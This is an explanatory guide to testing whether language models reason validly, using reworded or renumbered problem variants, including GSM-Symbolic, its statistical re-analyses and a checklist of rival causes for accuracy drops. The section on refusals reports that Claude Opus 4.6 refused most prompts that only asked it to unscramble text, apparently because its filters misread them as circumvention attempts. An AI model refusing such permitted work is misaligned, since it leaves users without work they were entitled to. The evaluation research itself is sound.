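The strict score counts one failure in five variants the same as five failures. Bayes' rule can weigh the passes and failures on a single problem. For each result, it multiplies the odds that the solver has a valid method by the ratio of that result's probability with a valid method to its probability with a wrong one.

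Suppose a valid method gives the right answer on 95% of new instances, allowing for slips, and a coincidental method does so on 10%. Each pass multiplies the odds that the method is valid by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the odds after three passes are 9.5³, about 857 to 1. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.9, or 1/18. After three passes and one failure, they are still about 48 to 1 in favour of a valid method, although the strict score for the problem is 0.

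The specific wrong answer can be much stronger evidence than the failure itself. Suppose the coincidental solver repeats the original answer whenever it fails, and one in 50 of the valid solver's errors gives that answer by chance. The valid solver then repeats the original answer on 0.1% of instances and the coincidental solver on 90%. One such repeat divides the odds by 900, which is enough to cancel out all three passes.

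The result also depends on how often the wrong method gives the right answer. The program with the faulty middle-of-three line is right for five of the six input orders. If it is the only alternative to a valid method with a 5% slip rate, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.833, or 1.14, so three passes raise them to about 1.5 to 1. If a wrong method agrees with the valid one on every instance the tester uses, both solvers pass equally often and the odds don't change. This happens when a solver who remembers the cyclists' meeting time takes VAR-MATH's versions of that problem.

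The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, and it covers only two possible methods. It also assumes that the instances are independent tests. If the same wrong rule gives the correct answer for five values of N, those five values count as only one test.

### Both right, both wrong, one right

With two versions of each problem, a tester can keep the results for each pair instead of reducing them to two accuracies. Jiang and Zhai, in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), divide the pairs into three groups. R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. The strict score is R, and the loose score is R + U/2.

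The two accuracies do not determine R. If a model gets 70% of the originals and 72% of the altered versions right, it could get both right in anywhere from 42% to 70% of pairs.

Jiang and Zhai tested this with pairs of puzzles about people standing in a line. In the first version, a model reads n − 1 statements about n people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The second version reverses the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order, which leaves the answer unchanged. Jiang and Zhai used 200 pairs at each of nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people. The models had to answer yes or no with little or no reasoning first.

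GPT-5-mini got both wordings right in only 54.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.9%. Its accuracy was still similar on the two versions, 70.0% on the first and 72.0% on the second, because the changes nearly cancelled out. It went from right to wrong on 278 pairs and from wrong to right on 314.

Much of the change in answers would have happened without any rewording. Jiang and Zhai also sent each original puzzle a second time, unchanged, and the last column below shows how often the two answers differed.

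| Model | Original right | Reworded right | Both right | One right | Answer changed on an identical repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 32.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 27.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 42.7% | 35.2% |

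Variation between repeats of the same wording accounts for about three-quarters of the pairs in which GPT-5-mini got only one version right, but less than a third of those for GPT-4.1. The comparison is approximate because Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original wording, and a model's answers might vary more on the other version.

More reasoning removed most of the inconsistency. GPT-5.4 changed its answer between versions in 20.8% of pairs without reasoning and in 0.6% at high reasoning effort. But consistency alone doesn't show that a method is valid, since a model that always said yes would also give consistent answers. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions in 75.3% of pairs but was right less than 60% of the time.

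Yes-or-no questions also make lucky answers common. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses counting problems whose answers are numbers, such as how many ways there are to arrange four items out of 14 under certain conditions. A program generates each problem in stiff, formal wording and computes the exact answer. For 300 problems, Zhou and colleagues added a version in natural language and had a solver confirm that it was equivalent. The last two columns of the table are derived from the paper's scores.

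| Model | Formal wording right | Natural wording right | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

When a model had to answer both wordings of a problem correctly, GPT-5.1 scored 8.0 points lower than on the formal wording alone, while GPT-5.5 scored only 0.8 points lower. If GPT-5.5's errors on the two wordings were unrelated, it would have answered both correctly in about 87.5% of pairs. It did better because it tended to make errors on both wordings of the same problems. Zhou and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero and don't report repeated runs of the same prompt, so their figures don't show how much of the older models' inconsistency comes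 from the wording.

Pairs with both answers wrong are worth reading because they may reveal a stable misunderstanding. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 208 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers in their tests. In some, the model treated a group of k items that had to stand together as having one fixed order, so it left out a factor of k!, the number of ways to order them. A solver that does this would get the problem wrong in any wording. In others, the model misread a condition in the formal text that a group was not "together". The condition meant only that the items must not all form one block, but the model took it to mean that no two of them could be adjacent. That error may be due as much to the wording as to the model.

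## Ruling out other reasons for a drop

Even under a fair scoring rule, a model can do worse on variants than on the original problems for reasons that have little to do with its method. For example, the new numbers may be harder to calculate with, or the new text may be ambiguous. The best-documented argument over such causes concerns GSM-Symbolic, the set of GSM8K-based templates that researchers at Apple published in October 2024.

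### What GSM-Symbolic found

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. These were arranged into 50 sets, each with one version of every original question. The paper tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI.

In one of the originals, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for a nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 62 − 48 = 14 balls. One instance of the template has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the tube holds 90 balls.

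Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that no original values remained in a template's text, that the original values met the template's conditions, and that the template gave the original answer when filled with them. They also read ten instances of each template, and reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Average accuracy was lower on the new versions than on the originals for 22 of the 25 models. Scores stayed close to the original scores when only the names changed, fell further when the numbers changed, and fell the most when both changed.

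Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the number of clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the bill to $24. A second added clause then takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings it to $18.

| Model | One clause removed | Standard | One clause added | Two clauses added |
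|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They point out that accuracy falls faster and faster as clauses are added, even though the number of steps grows at a steady rate.

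That pattern is weak evidence, because the added clauses may not be equally hard. Phi-3.5-mini lost 6% of its accuracy at the first step across the table, 21% at the second and 31% at the third. If the steps were equally hard, a solver making random errors would lose about the same share at each one. But in the phone example, the last clause requires the solver to compare the bill with a limit and then take a percentage, which is more work than applying a third price. As with structural changes, the larger drop may therefore reflect harder problems. Also, o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, showed no decline.

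### Whether the drop is larger than chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 sets. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* replies that chance alone would produce such variation. If Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of answering each question correctly, equal to its average score, its scores on random sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.4 points.

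Chance affects the original score too. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 originals right. By the blog post's method, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes the model's average of 82.1% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think a solver who understands a grade-school question should get it right practically every time.

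Neither calculation takes full advantage of the design, in which each original has 50 relatives built from the same template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this pairing. They reran the test on 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method for results that come in groups. If p is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, then

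log(p/(1 − p)) = a + u + bV.

Here a is the language model's general level, and u is an adjustment for the template, positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, so b measures how much the new versions change the odds of a right answer. The adjustment matters because results on instances of the same template aren't independent. For example, if a template requires percentages and a language model can't handle them, it will fail on all 50 instances for the same reason.

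To find out how much b depended on the choice of templates, Długosz and colleagues repeated the calculation 2,000 times. Each time they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Twenty tests at a 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant change, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

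The other models may also have lost accuracy. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the new versions, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. The test can't reliably detect drops of that size because it includes only 100 original problems, and each model answered each one once. Mathstral-7B's drop of 6.9 points was barely significant, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 was not.

Drops in 19 of 20 models also don't prove a general effect. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would do better on them. A tester would need more originals to address either problem, since more instances per template would not help much.

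The rerun also exposed a probable error in the 2024 figures. In five cases, an open model and its instruction-tuned version have the same average and spread on the new versions of the problems, which suggests that someone copied the results from one row to another. Gemma-7B, for instance, seemed to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, but Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. Llama-3-8B seemed to gain 13.6 points but lost 7.6 in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues instead suggest that differences in model versions and prompt details caused the discrepancies.

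### Larger numbers

In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer, the number of bouncy balls, ranges from 85 to 200. In the original question, the total is 62 and the answer is 14, so the template cannot generate the question it came from, as ICLR Blogposts points out. The automatic checks evidently did not cover this.

Bigger numbers cause more arithmetic slips, especially in small models. The blog post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original ones. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. However, it comes from one template, and the numbers in the others may be closer to their originals.

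Mirzadeh and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. At these rates, a solution with four calculations would contain no slips 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% of the time on GSM-Symbolic. By this estimate, slips account for about 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

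Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the questions and found that those in the new questions were clearly larger. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) was 0.12. This means that, at some size, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points lower in the new questions than in the originals.

They then measured each question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which roughly counts their digits. The original toy question has a load of 5.1, and the version with 238 toys has 7.4. When they added load to the mixed model, the change from old to new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

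A drop can lose statistical significance even when most of it remains. Długosz and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of a right answer on a new version by the odds on an original, so 1 means no change. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size may well explain much of its drop. For gemma-2b, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Most of that model's drop is still there, but the estimate is now too uncertain to rule out chance.

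### When bigger numbers change the reasoning

Długosz and colleagues argue that a failure of arithmetic should not count as a failure of reasoning. This would mean removing the effect of number size from the results. But Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a set of problems called GSM-Ranges and found that larger numbers can also lead a model to set up a problem wrongly.

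They made templates from 100 GSM8K questions that use only one- and two-digit numbers, then replaced the numbers with new ones at six levels of size. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the old one. At level 2, the numbers range from 100 to 1,000, and at level 6, from one million to ten million. When a question multiplies two quantities, they enlarged only one of them.

To separate errors of logic from slips, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o turn every wrong solution into a short program that followed the same steps, and then ran it. If the program gave the right answer, the tested model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number; otherwise, the error was in the logic. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not its text, because it tended to repair faulty solutions when it had the full text. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

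| Model | Logic errors, level 1 | Logic errors, level 6 | Other errors, level 1 | Other errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the extra errors were slips, but logic errors also rose in every model except GPT-4o and o3-mini. Much of that rise came between levels 1 and 2, where logic errors increased by 1.4 to 6.6 points in the nine models that took the full test. That step is closer to the change in GSM-Symbolic. Correcting for number size can therefore remove some real reasoning failures along with the slips.

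The rise could have other causes. A wrong formula is more likely to give the right answer by coincidence when the numbers are small (2 + 2 equals 2 × 2), so the method may miss more logic errors at level 1. Larger numbers also make the questions absurd. In one, Judy teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday, and a model might reasonably treat the number as a misprint.

The models could usually still produce the right approach. When Gemma 2 2B answered each question once, its logic was correct for 74% of questions at level 1 and 59% at level 6. Over 48 attempts per question, it found the correct logic at least once for 92% of questions at level 1 and 94% at level 6. Larger numbers in the questions therefore made it less likely to use a valid method that it was able to produce. With 48 attempts, it could have reached the correct logic by luck, so this doesn't show that it understood the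 method.

Shrestha and colleagues also took the calculations that models had got wrong in word problems and posed them again on their own. The models did much better. A separate arithmetic test, such as asking a model for 147 + 562, can therefore underestimate how often the model miscalculates while solving a problem. Checking the equations in the model's solutions avoids this.

### Prompts that separate the causes

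For the eight models with a significant drop, Długosz and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing the prompt. The standard prompt shows a model eight solved examples before the question. They kept the eight examples but rewrote the solutions in four ways:

- Plain rewording uses different phrases for the same steps. If the drop disappears, the model may have relied on the familiar wording.
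- A structured layout first lists the known quantities and the quantity to find. If this removes the drop when plain rewording doesn't, the model may have been losing track of which number belongs to what.
- Simple code asks for a short program, which the computer then runs. If only the code prompts remove the drop, arithmetic slips are the likely cause.
- Structured code combines the program with the list of quantities.

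The table shows accuracy on the originals and the new versions for the five models whose results Długosz and colleagues interpret individually.

| Model | Standard prompt | Plain rewording | Structured layout | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 45.0% → 37.0% | 63.0% → 46.0% | 63.0% → 66.6% | 66.0% → 63.8% |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% → 12.0% | 21.0% → 10.9% | 12.0% → 14.5% | 14.0% → 13.4% | 16.0% → 13.4% |
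| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 21.0% → 16.6% | 16.0% → 13.2% | 48.0% → 55.1% | 49.0% → 49.9% |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% → 61.1% | 67.0% → 61.5% | 72.0% → 71.2% | 68.0% → 65.8% | 68.0% → 67.9% |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 73.0% → 68.7% | 78.0% → 77.7% | 75.0% → 78.9% | 78.0% → 79.6% |

The evidence that arithmetic slips explain the drop is strongest for phi-2. It solved 39.7% of the new versions with the standard prompt and 66.6% when the computer did the calculations. But slips may not explain the whole drop, because adjusting for the size of the numbers only moved phi-2's odds ratio from 0.23 to 0.31. Phi-2 also left many questions blank with the standard prompt.

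Długosz and colleagues conclude that gemma-2b loses track of quantities, because the structured layout removed its drop and plain rewording did not. But the drop disappeared mostly because the model's score on the original problems fell from 19.0% to 12.0%. Its score on the new versions rose by only 2.5 points. A prompt that helps a model keep track of quantities should raise both scores.

They suggest that following an unfamiliar format while solving a problem overloads Llama-3-8B. With the two reworded prompts, the model often returned nothing, and its score on the originals fell from 55.0% to 21.0% and 16.0%. Overload would explain the low scores with those prompts, but not the 7.6 points the model had lost with the standard prompt.

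The drops for the remaining two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, were significant only with the standard prompt, and number size did not account for them, so Długosz and colleagues see no explanation except patterns learned from training data. This explanation fits Mathstral's results on MATH-Perturb, where the model seemed to have learned methods from the training set.

The argument is weaker for gemma-2-9b. With plain rewording it still lost 5.5 points, not much less than 7.9. The structured layout then raised its score by 10 points on the new versions and 3 on the originals, as one would expect if the model had been losing track of quantities. A drop may be statistically significant with one prompt and not with another even though the two drops are nearly the same size, so a tester has to compare them directly to show that the prompt matters.

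All the models in this analysis are open and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues left out newer models because they wanted to repeat the 2024 study. Their results are weak evidence about what causes errors in the leading models of 2026.

### Clauses that should not matter

The most widely cited result from GSM-Symbolic comes from a different test, GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that should not affect the answer. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

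With such clauses, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models turn statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean.

A solver could also subtract the small kiwis for a sensible reason. People who write word problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so a reader may assume that the small kiwis don't count. This explanation is less plausible for other examples. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is what he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. The stated prices are the current ones, so the correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

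Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models with worked examples. First they showed eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, which made little difference to several models. The models may still have sensibly taken the clause to be relevant, because a clause that appears only in the final question may look more important. Next they showed eight other solved questions that included such a clause but didn't use it in the solution. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse, which is stronger evidence of a real weakness, at least in those two small models.

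A replication in March 2026 tested the ambiguity directly. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. With all 945 included, the drop was about as large as in 2024.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. In one rejected clause, officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the player's total. An accepted clause described a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On the 117 accepted items, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. The models included GPT-4o, so better models alone don't explain the difference from 2024.

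The replication also has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the clauses it audited, while Opus 4.6 accepted 36%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. A more serious problem is that both auditors were language models. If a clause tends to mislead language models, the auditor may also call it relevant and remove it, which would leave only clauses that models easily dismiss. Apple's clauses may also have been clearer than the new ones. Human solvers who had never seen the original questions could settle which clauses are irrelevant.

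### Refusals and unfinished answers

A marking program normally counts a missing answer as a wrong one. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, and there this had a large effect on one model's score. The scrambling included writing every word backwards, mixing two problems word by word, and laying out the text in a grid to be read along a winding path. The prompt explained how to undo nearly every kind of scrambling.

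GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that required it to rearrange characters. Its safety filters may have misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its restrictions. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* counts refusals as failures, so the 52% figure does not measure how well the model reasons about scrambled problems.

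Several open models lost about half their accuracy, and refusals do not explain this. Some could not recover the original text, because scrambling breaks up the familiar chunks of letters in which they read. Others wrote long answers without solving the problem. When the text followed the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and solved nothing. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit also counted as failures.

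Long working can lower a model's accuracy even when the text is normal. The same team had models solve several unrelated problems in one response and graded only the last one. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem after solving others first. So a variant that needs much longer working might be harder for a model even if every step is easy.

Runaway answers occur on grade-school problems too. Długosz and colleagues gave phi-2 a question about hiring a car for six hours, one of them free. The first paid hour cost $13 and each later hour cost twice that, $26, so the correct total was $117. The model instead doubled the price again every hour and continued past the fortieth hour. When an answer lacks the expected closing phrase, the marking program takes the last number in the text, which in a case like this depends on where the model stopped.

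### A checklist of rival causes

Before attributing a drop to recall or a wrong rule, a tester can check for the other causes below. Several of the controls only require rereading or re-marking answers the tester already has.

| Rival cause | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The drop is small, or changes when the tester repeats the test | Compare each original with its own variants, and use more originals |
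| More opportunities to slip | The strict score falls much further than the loose score | Ask each original as many times as its variants, under the same rule |
| Harder arithmetic | The written steps are right but a calculation is wrong | Keep the number of digits the same, or have a computer do the calculations |
| Larger numbers that disrupt the reasoning | The solution still gives a wrong answer after a computer redoes its calculations | Compare new numbers of the same size as the originals with larger ones |
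| A harder problem | Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar problems of the same kind | Write new problems of equal difficulty that resemble no published one |
| Losing track of quantities | The model attaches a number to the wrong object | Have the model list the quantities first, for originals and variants alike |
| An unfamiliar prompt format | Scores on the originals fall too, or many answers are blank | Test both sets with at least two formats and compare the drops |
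| Ambiguous text or a wrong answer key | Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer | Have people solve the variants without seeing the key |
| Refusals, cut-off answers and marking errors | The response has no clear final answer | Count these cases separately, raise the length limit and reread a sample |
| Longer working | Errors appear late in long solutions | Compare with unfamiliar problems that need equally long solutions |
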